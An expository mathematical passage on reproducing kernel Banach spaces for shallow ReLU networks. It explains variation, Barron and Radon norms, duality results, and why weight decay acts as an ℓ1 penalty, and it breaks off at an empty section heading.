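# Reproducing kernel Banach spaces for shallow neural networks and the norms they induce

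## Shallow networks, function norms and kernel methods

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights, and training changes those numbers until the function reproduces a set of examples. The simplest useful kind has one hidden layer. For an input x, a list of d numbers, it computes

f(x) = Σ_k v_k σ(w_k·x − b_k).

Each term of the sum is a neuron. It weights the inputs by w_k, subtracts a bias b_k, applies a fixed function σ (the activation) and multiplies the result by an output weight v_k. Such a sum is called a shallow network. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), written [t]_+. With a single input, the graph of a shallow ReLU network is a broken line with at most one kink per neuron.

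The theory of reproducing kernel Banach spaces treats a shallow network as a point in a space of functions. Its norm, a measure of the function's size, depends only on the function and not on the weights that produce it. Interest in such a norm comes from a puzzle about fitting and prediction.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a shallow network of 512 neurons and about 1.2 million weights on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. With the correct labels, the network classified every training image correctly and 50.5% of the test images. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, it fitted 99.3% of them and scored 10.6% on the test images, about chance level. The architecture and training method were the same in both runs, so neither can account for the difference in prediction.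 They also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, draws the usual conclusion that an informative account of generalization must include something further, such as norms, margins or the bias of the algorithm.

A wider network does not necessarily overfit more. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained shallow ReLU networks of increasing width with no explicit penalty on the weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden neurons were enough for zero training error, yet the test error kept falling as they added more. It also kept falling in a smaller experiment with five percent of the labels randomised. They suggested that training favours functions of low complexity, perhaps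 measured by a norm, but said they did not know which measure of complexity was involved.

We need to explain which function training selects from the many that fit the data, and why that function should predict well.

### Fitting a curve through three points

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The standard remedy is to minimise the empirical risk, which is a function's average error on the training data, plus λ times a regulariser, which assigns each function a penalty that does not depend on the data. The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the risk.

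A common penalty is ∫(f″)², the total squared curvature. *The theory and application of penalized methods* (Heckman, 2011) reviews the result that the minimiser is a cubic smoothing spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at the data points. A large λ pushes the curve towards a straight line, which has zero penalty. In the limit as λ shrinks to zero, the curve passes through the points exactly. For the three points above, this limiting curve is a rounded arch with penalty 6, given by f(t) = 1.5t − 0.5t³ between 0 and 1 and its mirror image between 1 and 2.

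### Spaces of functions, and why point values matter

A norm assigns to each function f a length ‖f‖. Only the zero function has length zero, doubling a function doubles its length, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. A space is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit inside the space. The rational numbers are not complete, since 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approach √2, which is not rational. A Banach space is a complete space with a norm. A Hilbert space is a Banach space whose norm comes from an inner product ⟨f, g⟩, through ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. The inner product also defines when two functions are perpendicular.

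The curvature price is almost a norm of this kind. Its one defect is that straight lines cost nothing, which makes it a seminorm. Heckman repairs this by adding the value and slope at the left end of the interval. On [0, 2] the inner product is

⟨f, g⟩ = f(0)g(0) + f′(0)g′(0) + ∫ f″(u)g″(u) du.

This space is also useful for learning because functions that are close in norm have close values at each point, and data consist of values at points. Many natural norms lack this property. Under the norm √(∫f²), for example, a spike of height 1 and width ε has a norm close to zero when ε is small, but its value at the peak is 1. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a Hilbert space of functions in which evaluation at each point is continuous, meaning that for each x there is a constant C_x with |f(x)| ≤ C_x‖f‖ for every f in the space.

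The spline space passes the test, and the reason is worth seeing. Any function in it satisfies

f(t) = f(0) + f′(0)t + ∫ f″(u)[t − u]_+ du,

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |f(t)| ≤ √(1 + t² + t³/3) ‖f‖.

Whenever evaluation is continuous, the space contains, for each point s, a function K(s, ·) whose inner product with f is f(s). The function K is called the kernel. For the spline space, K(s, t) = 1 + st + K₁(s, t), where K₁(s, t) = ∫[s − u]_+[t − u]_+ du. A kernel can also come from a feature map φ, which sends each input to a vector, possibly with infinitely many components, so that K(s, t) = ⟨φ(s), φ(t)⟩. Every function in the RKHS is then linear in the features. For the spline space, φ(t) consists of 1, t, and the ReLUs [t − u]_+ for all u in the interval.

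The representer theorem uses the kernel to reduce an infinite search to a finite one. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba found it around 1970 while working on splines. Wahba (2013), in *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment*, recalls that one of them, probably Kimeldorf, thought it too trivial to submit. Any candidate is the sum of a straight line, a combination of the functions K₁(t_j, ·) at the data points t_j, and a remainder r perpendicular to all of these. The value of r at a data point is its inner product with the kernel there, which is zero. So r does not change the fit but adds ‖r‖² to the penalty, and the best choice is r = 0. For the three points, the theorem gives f(t) = 1.5t + 6K₁(1, t) − 3K₁(2, t), the same arch as before.

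*Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2021) reviews the general problem of minimising a convex loss plus a squared RKHS norm penalty. The minimiser is unique and equals Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i), with one coefficient for each of the n training points. For squared error, the coefficients solve a system of n linear equations. Methods that work this way are called kernel methods.

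### From a sum of neurons to an integral

Kernel methods are tidy because they are linear in their parameters. Adding two parameter vectors adds the corresponding functions. Finite networks lack this property, as Rosasco stresses in *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*, a lecture for an MIT course. For example, the one-neuron networks [x]_+ and [−x]_+ have output weight 1 and input weights 1 and −1, respectively. The sum of the two functions is |x|, but adding their weights gives output weight 2 and input weight 0, which is the zero function. The size of the weights also does not measure the size of the function, because halving a ReLU neuron's output weight v and doubling its input weight w and bias b leaves the neuron unchanged.

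Linearity returns if one changes what counts as the parameter. Write θ = (w, b) for a neuron's inner weights, and imagine every possible θ present at once. A signed measure μ spreads positive and negative weight over this set of neurons, and the network becomes

f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x − b) dμ(w, b).

A finite network is the special case in which μ is a finite sum of point masses, of size v_k at θ_k. Adding two measures now adds the corresponding functions, since placing two networks side by side pools their neurons. The drawback of this linearity is that the parameter is infinite-dimensional.

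A cubic spline can be written as an infinitely wide ReLU network plus a straight line. In the formula for f(t) above, the integral runs over ReLU neurons [t − u]_+ with every bias u in the interval, and the neuron with bias u has output weight density f″(u). The curvature penalty ∫(f″)² is the continuous version of the sum of squared output weights. The cubic spline therefore minimises an L2 norm on the network's output weights, with no penalty on the straight line.

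*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) treats the general case of functions f(x) = ∫ p(θ)σ(w·x − b) dτ(θ), where τ is a fixed probability distribution over neurons θ = (w, b) and p is a density. Several densities may produce the same f, so the norm of f is the infimum of a norm of p over all of them. The L2 norm √(∫p² dτ) gives an RKHS with kernel K(x, x′) = ∫ σ(w·x − b)σ(w·x′ − b) dτ. In practice, one can approximate learning in this space by drawing many neurons at random from τ, freezing them, and training only the output weights under a squared penalty. The L1 norm ∫|p| dτ gives a Banach space whose norm, called the variation norm, does not come from an inner product. A Banach space of functions with continuous point evaluation is a reproducing kernel Banach space (RKBS).

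Replacing squares with absolute values changes which functions have a small penalty. Consider the tent through the three points, t − 2[t − 1]_+, which is a straight line plus one neuron. Round off its corner over a width ε, so that f″ = −2/ε there and zero elsewhere. As the corner sharpens, the squared penalty, 4/ε, grows without limit, whereas ∫|f″| stays at 2. The arch has the smallest squared penalty of any curve through the points, and the tent's is infinite. The tent has the smallest absolute penalty, 2 compared with 3 for the arch. *A representer theorem for deep neural networks* (2018) treats the absolute penalty for general data on a line, where some minimisers are always broken lines with at most M − 2 kinks for M points.

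In the limit of a sharp corner, the density becomes a point mass, which no ordinary density can represent. The theory therefore needs measures. Bartolucci and colleagues point out that a space built from densities alone would leave out every network of finite width. For measures, the L1 norm becomes the total mass ∫ d|μ|, which is Σ|v_k| for finitely many neurons. The inner weights must be bounded for this norm to be meaningful, because otherwise one could shrink v_k towards zero and enlarge w_k and b_k to compensate.

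Bach compares the two spaces. Since τ is a probability distribution, ∫|p| dτ never exceeds √(∫p² dτ), so every function in the RKHS is also in the Banach space, with no greater norm. The converse fails because a single neuron has variation norm at most 1 but in general does not belong to the RKHS, which is a serious limitation for a theory of networks. The Banach space is harder to compute with. For n data points there is still a minimiser with at most n neurons, but they are not known in advance, whereas the data directly determine the kernel functions in the classical representer theorem.

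Rosasco notes that the RKHS is typically universal already, meaning that it can approximate any reasonable function if one allows a large enough norm. The larger Banach space therefore typically can't approximate more functions, but the two spaces differ in the norms they assign to functions. Rosasco also tells students that shallow networks often do no better than kernel methods in practice, so this difference matters only for problems whose solutions have a small norm in one space and a large norm in the other.

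### What a norm would have to do

A norm can explain why trained networks predict well only if training finds functions of small norm, small norm implies low test error, and the target function that generated the data has small norm. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Plain gradient descent has no norm penalty, so it is not obvious that training finds small norms. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on a few examples at a time, converges to a solution of small norm. For shallow ReLU networks with one input, *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) identifies two regimes, determined by the relative size of the two layers' initial weights. In the kernel regime, only the output weights move, and training produces a smooth curve of low curvature,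 which is exactly a cubic spline if the initial kinks are spread uniformly. In the adaptive regime, the kinks migrate to the data points and the result is close to a broken line. The same architecture and data can therefore produce a function like the arch or one like the tent. However, the adaptive result describes the function's shape, and a broken line with kinks at the data does not necessarily have the smallest variation norm.

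The step from small norm to low test error has better theoretical support, but the theory covers sets of functions rather than individual ones. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error over the whole set of functions with norm at most B, and the bound is useful when that set is small enough. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that this bound is easily mistaken for a theorem about individual simple functions, which they have not found in the literature. They add that norm-based bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because if labels are noisy enough that even the best classifier errs on a fraction q of cases, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however much data there is.

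When the labels are noise-free values of a target function with norm B, the target itself fits the data, so the minimum-norm interpolant (the function of smallest norm that fits the data exactly) has norm at most B. This confines the interpolant to a small set of functions when B is small, but when B is large the interpolant may look little like the target. For example, suppose the target is sin(10πt) on [0, 1], sampled at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. All six labels are zero, so minimizing the curvature penalty (the integral of the squared second derivative) gives a flat line at zero, while the target has a penalty of about 487,000.

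The choice of norm is also an assumption about the target function. Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasize that a norm is low only relative to a particular description of the functions. At t = 0.5 the arch has the value 0.6875 and the tent 0.5. Each curve has the smallest norm of any curve through the three points, measured in its own norm, and the points don't determine which prediction is right.

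## Building a Banach space of functions from neurons

The penalty that is lower for the tent than for the arch is the total mass of a measure on neurons. It does not directly give a norm on functions, because many measures can produce the same function and the integral over neurons diverges for some measures. The theory of reproducing kernel Banach spaces deals with both problems.

### Continuous evaluation without an inner product

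A Banach space of functions on a set X is an RKBS if it meets just the condition already stated for an RKHS, |f(x)| ≤ C_x‖f‖ for each x in X. This condition is easy to meet. Spek, Heeringa and colleagues (2023), in *Duality for Neural Networks through Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, mention the bounded continuous functions with the supremum of |f| as the norm, which satisfy it with C_x = 1 at every point.

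Many of the tools of kernel methods no longer apply, however. Evaluation at x is a linear map from functions to numbers, and the continuous maps of this kind form a second Banach space, the dual. In a Hilbert space, the Riesz representation theorem matches each element of the dual with an element of the space itself, and evaluation at x is matched with the kernel function K(x, ·). A general Banach space has no such matching. For example, the dual of the continuous functions on [0, 1] consists of measures, and evaluation at x is a unit point mass at x. Since a point mass is not a continuous function, no element of the space can serve as K(x, ·).

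A weaker kind of kernel is still possible. Spek and colleagues use the definition by Lin, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in which K(x, w) takes a point x from X and a point w from a possibly different set Ω. For each x, pairing the function K(x, ·) on Ω with f gives f(x). If X and Ω differ, the kernel cannot be symmetric, because its arguments cannot be swapped. It also cannot be positive definite, since that property concerns the matrix of values K(x_i, x_j) at pairs of inputs. For a shallow network, the natural kernel is the neuron σ(w·x − b), with a data point as one argument and the inner weights as the other.

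### From round unit balls to the ℓ1 norm

Spek and colleagues credit Canu, Mary and Rakotomamonjy (2003) with the idea of building a Banach theory on continuous evaluation. Haizhang Zhang, Yuesheng Xu and Jun Zhang developed the theory in *Reproducing kernel Banach spaces for machine learning* (2009), keeping as much Hilbert structure as they could. According to Bartolucci and colleagues, the spaces in this work are reflexive, meaning that the dual of the dual is the original space. The representer theorem also requires uniform convexity, meaning that the midpoint of two well-separated points on the surface of the unit ball must lie inside the ball by a definite margin. On such a space, every continuous linear functional can be represented by a semi-inner product, which is like an inner product but need not be symmetric.

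The ℓ1 norm fails this requirement. In the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have ℓ1 norm 1, and so does their midpoint. The flat faces and corners of the ℓ1 ball also make the norm useful, because they favour solutions with few nonzero coefficients. Guohui Song, Haizhang Zhang and Fred Hickernell studied this case in *Reproducing kernel Banach spaces with the ℓ1 norm* (2013). They replaced the inner product with a bilinear form that pairs elements of two different spaces, and started from a kernel that satisfies certain admissibility conditions. Their kernel still takes both arguments from the set of inputs. As Bartolucci and colleagues point out, this excludes neural networks, because their building blocks are indexed by weights.

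### Parameters, features and the quotient

Bartolucci and colleagues start from features and not from a kernel. They choose a Banach space F of parameters and a map φ that sends each input x to an element of the dual of F, that is, to a continuous linear rule for reading a number off a parameter. Each parameter μ then defines a function

f_μ(x) = ⟨φ(x), μ⟩,

where the brackets denote the rule φ(x) applied to μ. The norm of a function is the infimum of ‖μ‖ over all parameters μ with f_μ = f.

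Evaluation at each point x is continuous in this space, because every μ that represents f satisfies |f(x)| ≤ ‖φ(x)‖‖μ‖, and taking the infimum over these μ gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖φ(x)‖‖f‖. Conversely, every RKBS arises in this way, since one can take F to be the space itself and φ(x) to be evaluation at x.

For networks, F is the space of finite signed measures on a set Θ of neurons, with total mass as its norm, and φ(x) integrates the neurons' outputs at x against the measure:

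f_μ(x) = ∫ σ(w·x − b) β(w, b) dμ(w, b).

The factor β is a fixed function. The result is an integral RKBS whose norm is the variation norm.

The map from measures to functions is linear but may not be one-to-one. Let N be the set of measures whose function is zero at every input. Two measures represent the same function exactly when their difference lies in N, so each function f_μ corresponds to a family of measures μ + N. The space of these families is the quotient of the space of measures by N, and the norm of f_μ is the distance from μ to N. Because N is closed, the quotient is complete, so the functions form a Banach space.

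### One function from two pairs of neurons

Take inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU neurons with w = 1 or w = −1 and biases between −2 and 2, and set β = 1. The function f(x) = x has at least two representations:

x = [x]_+ − [−x]_+

x = ½[x + 1]_+ − ½[1 − x]_+

The pair with kinks at zero has total mass 2, and the pair with kinks at the ends of the interval has total mass 1. The difference of the two measures consists of four point masses and represents the zero function on the interval, so it belongs to N. The path norm computed from the weights of the network [x]_+ − [−x]_+ is 2, twice the variation norm.

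Any measure that represents the function x has total mass at least 1. Between x = −1 and x = 1, a neuron with w = ±1 changes by at most 2, so a measure of total mass m changes the output by at most 2m. The function x changes by 2, so m ≥ 1.

The smallest total mass depends on the set of inputs. On the whole real line, the pair with kinks at −1 and 1 does not work, because it equals x only on [−1, 1]. Far to the right, only the neurons with w = 1 are active, so their signed mass must equal the slope, 1. Far to the left, only those with w = −1 are active, and their signed mass must be −1. The total mass is therefore at least 2, and [x]_+ − [−x]_+ attains this bound.

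### Why ReLU neurons need a smoothing function

The example restricted the biases to a bounded interval. Without a restriction, a measure of finite mass may fail to define a function. For example, if we put mass 1/k² on the neuron [x + k]_+ for each k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the total mass is π²/6, but the value at x = 0 is the sum of k/k² = 1/k over all k, which is infinite.

Bartolucci and colleagues introduce the smoothing function β to prevent this. They require σ(w·x − b)β(w, b) to stay bounded over all neurons for each fixed x. This condition is necessary and sufficient for the integral to converge for every finite measure. For ReLU they give all input weights length 1 and use β = 1/(1 + b²) as an example. The sum above then becomes Σ 1/(k(1 + k²)), which is finite. The slower-decaying choice 1/(1 + |b|) would also keep the product bounded, but the product would tend to 1 as b goes to −∞, and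 their proof that minimisers exist requires it to tend to zero.

Earlier work by Parhi and Nowak (2021) on ReLU networks had no such factor. Bartolucci and colleagues object that the integral formula in that work holds only for rapidly decaying measures, and that an integral operator extended to a larger space may not still be given by an integral. The standard example is the Fourier transform, which loses its pointwise integral formula when extended to square-integrable functions.

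The factor does not change which finite networks belong to the space, because the output weights absorb it, but it does change their norm. Producing v[w·x − b]_+ takes a point mass of size v/β(w, b), so with β = 1/(1 + b²) a neuron whose kink lies at distance 3 from the origin needs a point mass ten times as large as one with the same v and its kink at the origin. Weight decay often leaves the biases out, and then it has no such extra penalty for distant kinks. The norm also changes when all the data are shifted by a constant. On a bounded set of inputs, one can avoid both effects by bounding the biases, as in the example.

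### Exchanging data and parameters

Spek and colleagues absorb β into the kernel and write φ(x, w) for the product, where w now includes the bias. They assume that φ is continuous and vanishes at infinity. A measure μ on the parameters gives a network, f(x) = ∫ φ(x, w) dμ(w). A measure ρ on the data gives a function of the parameters,

g(w) = ∫ φ(x, w) dρ(x).

If ρ puts mass λ_i on each data point x_i, then g(w) = Σ λ_i φ(x_i, w), the weighted sum of neuron w's outputs over the data. The order of integration does not matter, so ∫ f dρ = ∫ g dμ, and this common value is the pairing of f with g.

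Let G be the space of these functions g, with the largest value of |g| as the norm. Evaluation at a parameter is continuous in this norm, so G is an RKBS over the parameters. To make G complete, one must add limits of sequences, which leaves its dual unchanged. Spek and colleagues prove that the space of networks is the dual of G. Their abstract instead describes the data-side space as the dual of the network space, but they note in the body that this fails because the continuous functions that vanish at infinity do not form a reflexive space.

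The theorem expresses the variation norm, defined as a minimum, as a maximum. The norm of f is the largest value of ∫ f dρ over all data measures ρ for which |g(w)| ≤ 1 at every neuron, so any such ρ gives a lower bound. For f(x) = x on [−1, 1], let ρ have mass ½ at x = 1 and mass −½ at x = −1. Then g(w, b) = ½[w − b]_+ − ½[−w − b]_+, which never exceeds 1 in absolute value when w = ±1, and ∫ f dρ = ½ + ½ = 1. The norm is therefore at least 1, and the representation of mass 1 given earlier shows that it is at most 1, so it equals 1 and no search over measures is needed.

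The dual of the regularised fitting problem has only one unknown λ_i for each of the n data points, but it has a constraint, |Σ λ_i φ(x_i, w)| ≤ 1, for every possible neuron with parameters w.

### A kernel chosen to suit the function

Suppose a measure μ of total mass m represents f. Divide its absolute value by m to get a probability distribution π over neurons. Then

f(x) = ∫ φ(x, w) h(w) dπ(w),

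where h takes only the values m and −m. Because |h| is constant, its L1 norm and its L2 norm under π are both m. The function f therefore belongs to the RKHS with kernel K_π(x, x′) = ∫ φ(x, w)φ(x′, w) dπ(w), and its norm there is at most m. By the inequality that Bach uses to compare the two kinds of space, no distribution π can give f an RKHS norm below its variation norm. It follows that the integral RKBS is the union of these Hilbert spaces over all π, and that the variation norm is the infimum of the RKHS norms. Spek and colleagues prove this for Lp norms with any finite p ≥ 1. Weinan E, Chao Ma and Lei Wu had earlier proved the Hilbert case for their own space of networks.

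The two pairs of neurons for f(x) = x illustrate the choice of π. Half the probability on [x + 1]_+ and half on [1 − x]_+ gives

K(x, x′) = ½(x + 1)(x′ + 1) + ½(1 − x)(1 − x′) = 1 + xx′,

the kernel of ordinary linear regression, in which f has norm 1. Half on [x]_+ and half on [−x]_+ gives a kernel equal to xx′/2 when x and x′ have the same sign and zero otherwise, and there f has norm 2.

A kernel method fixes π independently of the target. The variation norm is the smallest RKHS norm the target can have over all choices of π. Choosing π for the target helps only if training can find a good π, and this search is not a convex problem, unlike fitting with a fixed kernel.

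### Barron, variation and Radon spaces

Several groups arrived at spaces of this kind in different ways. Spek and colleagues note that Bach's F1, the L1-type space of the previous section, is the same space as the integral RKBS.

E, Ma and Wu call their function space the Barron space. They place a probability distribution on triples (a, w, b), where a is the output weight. For ReLU, they define the norm as the infimum of the average of |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b|) over all distributions that represent the function, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute input weights. Spek and colleagues prove that this space is an integral RKBS. Multiplying the distribution by a(‖w‖₁ + |b|) and integrating over a gives a signed measure on (w, b). Dividing each neuron by ‖w‖₁ + |b| compensates for the extra factor, and this division serves as the smoothing function.

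Siegel and Xu (2022), in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*, use a definition that does not involve measures. They start from a dictionary, a set of functions such as all ReLU neurons of a given kind, and form the finite linear combinations whose absolute coefficients sum to at most 1. The variation norm of f is the smallest c for which f/c is a limit of such combinations. They prove that if the dictionary is compact, this norm equals the smallest total mass of a measure representing f. The equality can fail without compactness. For example, suppose the dictionary consists of smooth sigmoids, which rise from 0 to 1, with arbitrarily large input weights. Increasingly steep sigmoids approach a step function, which therefore has norm at most 1, but a finite measure on smooth sigmoids cannot produce a jump.

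For ReLU, Siegel and Xu use input weights of length 1 and biases in an interval slightly wider than the domain requires, which makes the dictionary compact. On a bounded domain, the resulting norm agrees with the Barron norm up to a factor that can grow like √d, because ‖w‖₁ for a vector w of length 1 ranges from 1, when w points along an axis, to √d, when all its entries have equal size.

They also compare it with the Radon bounded-variation seminorm of Parhi and Nowak, which has a formula in terms of integrals over hyperplanes. It equals the variation norm once one makes affine functions (linear functions plus constants) free and takes the cheapest extension of f from the bounded domain to the whole space. So the spaces contain the same functions on a bounded domain, but the norms can disagree about the size of a very simple one:

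| Space | Inputs | Charge for v[w·x − b]_+ with v, b ≥ 0 | Size of f(x) = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation space of Siegel and Xu | [−1, 1] | v‖w‖₂, biases in a fixed interval | 1 |
| Barron space | [−1, 1] | v(‖w‖₁ + b) | 2 |
| Radon bounded-variation space | [−1, 1], cheapest extension | v‖w‖₂, affine functions free | 0 |
| Integral RKBS of Bartolucci and colleagues, β = 1/(1 + b²) | real line | v(1 + b²), ‖w‖₂ = 1 | 2 |

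The Barron value follows from the duality argument, using mass 1 at x = 1 and mass −1 at x = −1. A bound that uses "the" norm of a target function is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these norms is meant.

The spectral Barron space differs from the Barron space despite its name. It measures f by ∫(1 + |ξ|)^s |f̂(ξ)| dξ, where f̂ is the Fourier transform of an extension of f. Siegel and Xu show that it is the variation space of a dictionary of waves rather than neurons. For s ≥ 1, every f in the space has a continuous derivative, so a ReLU neuron with its kink inside the domain does not belong to it.

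### An infimum, or a unique measure

Most of these papers define the norm as an infimum over measures. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, use the term integral RKBS only when no infimum is needed. They require the functions κ(x, ·), one for each input x, to vanish at infinity on the parameter set, and the linear combinations of these functions to come arbitrarily close to every continuous function that vanishes at infinity. They show that this density condition holds exactly when different measures give different functions, so the norm of f is the total mass of the one measure that represents it.

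Gaussian kernels satisfy the condition, but plain ReLU neurons do not, even on the whole real line. The triangular bump that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1 has the representations

[x + 1]_+ − 2[x]_+ + [x − 1]_+ and [−1 − x]_+ − 2[−x]_+ + [1 − x]_+.

One measure uses only right-facing neurons and the other only left-facing ones. Both have total mass 4, the least possible, so even the minimal measure is not unique.

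Bartolucci and colleagues show that this ambiguity comes from pairs of neurons (w, b) and (−w, −b), which have their kink in the same place. Since [t]_+ − [−t]_+ = t, a measure that gives opposite masses to the two neurons in each pair produces only an affine function. Every measure splits into a part with equal masses on each pair, which the function determines uniquely, and a part with opposite masses, which it does not. They also describe a variant that keeps one neuron from each pair, which makes the measure unique but loses some functions. For instance, if one keeps only w = 1 on the real line, the space no longer contains [−x]_+, because every remaining function grows more slowly than |x| towards −∞.

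Ongie and Parhi obtain uniqueness by adding an unpenalized affine term to the network, a skip connection from input to output. A neuron and its mirror image then differ only by an unpenalized affine function, so one can replace both by |w·x − b|/2. For the bump, this averages its two representations and gives ½|x + 1| − |x| + ½|x − 1|. Next they subtract from each neuron the affine function that agrees with it at a few reference points. With one input the reference points are 0 and 1, and the corrected neuron is exactly zero at x whenever its kink lies outside the smallest interval that contains 0, 1 and x. Distant neurons are therefore zero at any given x, so the construction needs no β.

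Both definitions are valid, but they describe different penalties. The skip-connection version suits networks with an unpenalised skip connection. In a network without one, ordinary neurons must represent the affine part of a function, and the infimum includes the penalty on those neurons. Uniqueness also fails if X is a finite data set, because n inputs give only n functions κ(x_i, ·), and their linear combinations cannot approximate every continuous function on a parameter set with more than n points. A norm for functions defined only on the training points therefore requires the infimum.

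### Two meanings of "feature map"

A second disagreement concerns whether every RKBS has a feature map. Bartolucci and colleagues prove that it does. In *Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks* (2026), de la Higuera, Herrera and Velasco argue that continuous evaluation does not guarantee one. Both results are correct because the two papers use "feature map" in different senses.

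Bartolucci and colleagues start with a Banach space F of parameters and let φ(x) be any element of its dual. De la Higuera and colleagues start with features in a Banach space W of functions, and their parameters are the continuous linear functionals on the closed span of the features. They call an RKBS of this stricter kind featured. It must itself be the dual of some space, called a predual, and evaluation at each x must come from an element of that predual. The distinction disappears in a Hilbert space, which is its own dual and its own predual.

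Their counterexample is the space of continuous functions on the real line that tend to zero at infinity, with the largest value of |f| as the norm. Evaluation is continuous with C_x = 1. To show that the space has no predual, they use extreme points, which are the points of the unit ball that are not midpoints of two others. By classical theorems, the unit ball of every dual space has extreme points, but this ball has none. Any f in it is small far from the origin, so one can add or subtract a low bump there without leaving the ball, and f is the midpoint of the two results. The 2021 theorem still supplies a feature map for this space, but a trivial one, in which the parameter that represents a function is the function itself.

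The stricter meaning is more useful for studying learning, because the predual provides the compactness that existence proofs rely on. The 2021 results for networks still stand. When Bartolucci and colleagues need minimisers, they add the same requirement as a separate hypothesis. They assume that the product of the neuron and β vanishes at infinity, which places φ(x) in the predual of the space of measures. With β = 1/(1 + b²), the ReLU space is therefore featured in the stricter sense too.

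In *Generalized Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, Felipe-Sosa (2026) keeps the 2021 meaning and extends it to functions whose values lie in a Banach space, such as networks whose output is the solution of a differential equation. The condition on evaluation becomes ‖f(x)‖ ≤ C_x‖f‖, and φ(x) becomes a bounded linear operator from parameters to outputs. He calls the pair (F, φ) a configuration and shows that one function space can have infinitely many. He also describes networks with one hidden layer as a finite-dimensional subspace of the integral RKBS, but this is true only if the inner weights are fixed. If they are free, the sum of two K-neuron networks can need 2K neurons, so the K-neuron networks do not form a subspace.

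## Why weight decay acts as an ℓ1 penalty on functions of one variable

The variation norm sums the absolute values of the output weights, but people rarely train networks with that penalty. They use weight decay, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A squared penalty on the output weights alone leads to a kernel method, as it did for cubic splines. Weight decay has a different effect on a ReLU network because it penalizes both layers, and the weights in one layer can shrink while those in the other grow without changing the function.

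### Rescaling a neuron

Multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number γ and divide its output weight by γ. The neuron computes the same function as before:

(v/γ)[γw·x − γb]_+ = v[w·x − b]_+.

If the penalty leaves out the bias, the neuron rescaled by γ contributes ½(v²/γ² + γ²‖w‖²) to it. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, this is at least the neuron's path norm |v|‖w‖, with equality when γ² = |v|/‖w‖. For example, a neuron with v = 8 and w = 2 contributes ½(64 + 4) = 34. Rescaling with γ = 2 makes both weights 4 and reduces the contribution to the path norm, 16. The excess over the path norm is always ½(|v| − ‖w‖)², which is 18 for the original weights.

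Neyshabur and colleagues applied this argument to whole networks. The loss depends only on the function the network computes, so weights that minimise the penalised loss must have |v| = ‖w‖ at every neuron. Minimising the loss plus (λ/2)Σ(v_k² + ‖w_k‖²) therefore gives the same functions as minimising the loss plus λΣ|v_k|‖w_k‖. Rescaling every neuron so that ‖w_k‖ = 1 turns the penalty into λΣ|v_k|, an ℓ1 penalty on the output weights. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, state the balance condition for any ReLU unit in a network of any architecture. They trace an early version to 1998 and say it became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015.

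Because it acts as an ℓ1 penalty, weight decay removes a neuron entirely when its effect on the loss is too small, whereas a squared penalty on its output only shrinks it. Suppose a network has one neuron, v[wx]_+, with no bias, and is trained on one data point at x = 1 with a positive target y. If the output at that point is p and the loss is ½(p − y)², weight decay amounts to the penalty λ|p|, and the best output is y − λ if y > λ and zero otherwise. With a squared penalty ½λp², the best output is y/(1 + λ). For λ = 1, a target of 3 gives an output of 2 under weight decay and 1.5 under the squared penalty, while a target of 0.5 gives 0 and 0.25. In a network with several outputs, v_k is a vector and the penalty becomes λΣ‖v_k‖‖w_k‖, which tends to remove a neuron's connections to all outputs together.

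Even a very small λ matters, because weights of arbitrarily large norm can represent the same function, and without a penalty they all have the same loss. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that, as λ goes to zero, the minimisers of the penalised loss stay bounded and can accumulate only at weights of the smallest norm among those that minimise the unpenalised loss.

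### From the path norm to the variation norm

Rescaling reduces the squared weights to the path norm of one particular set of neurons, but another set may compute the same function with a smaller path norm. The network 3[x]_+ − 2[x]_+ has path norm 5 and computes [x]_+, which a single neuron computes with path norm 1. Reducing the path norm from 5 to 1 requires merging the two neurons, which rescaling cannot do. Minimising the penalised loss over all weights allows such changes. As *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) states, the smallest path norm over all finite networks that compute f equals the variation seminorm of f.

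Weight decay on the weights and the variation norm on functions give the same minimum if the network is wide enough. Neyshabur and colleagues show that more than n neurons are enough for n data points, using an older result that some optimal measure consists of at most n + 1 point masses. The problem is convex in the function but not in the weights, and the equivalence concerns global minimisers. If training stops elsewhere, the path norm of the weights is only an upper bound on the variation norm of the function.

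### The cost of a function on the real line

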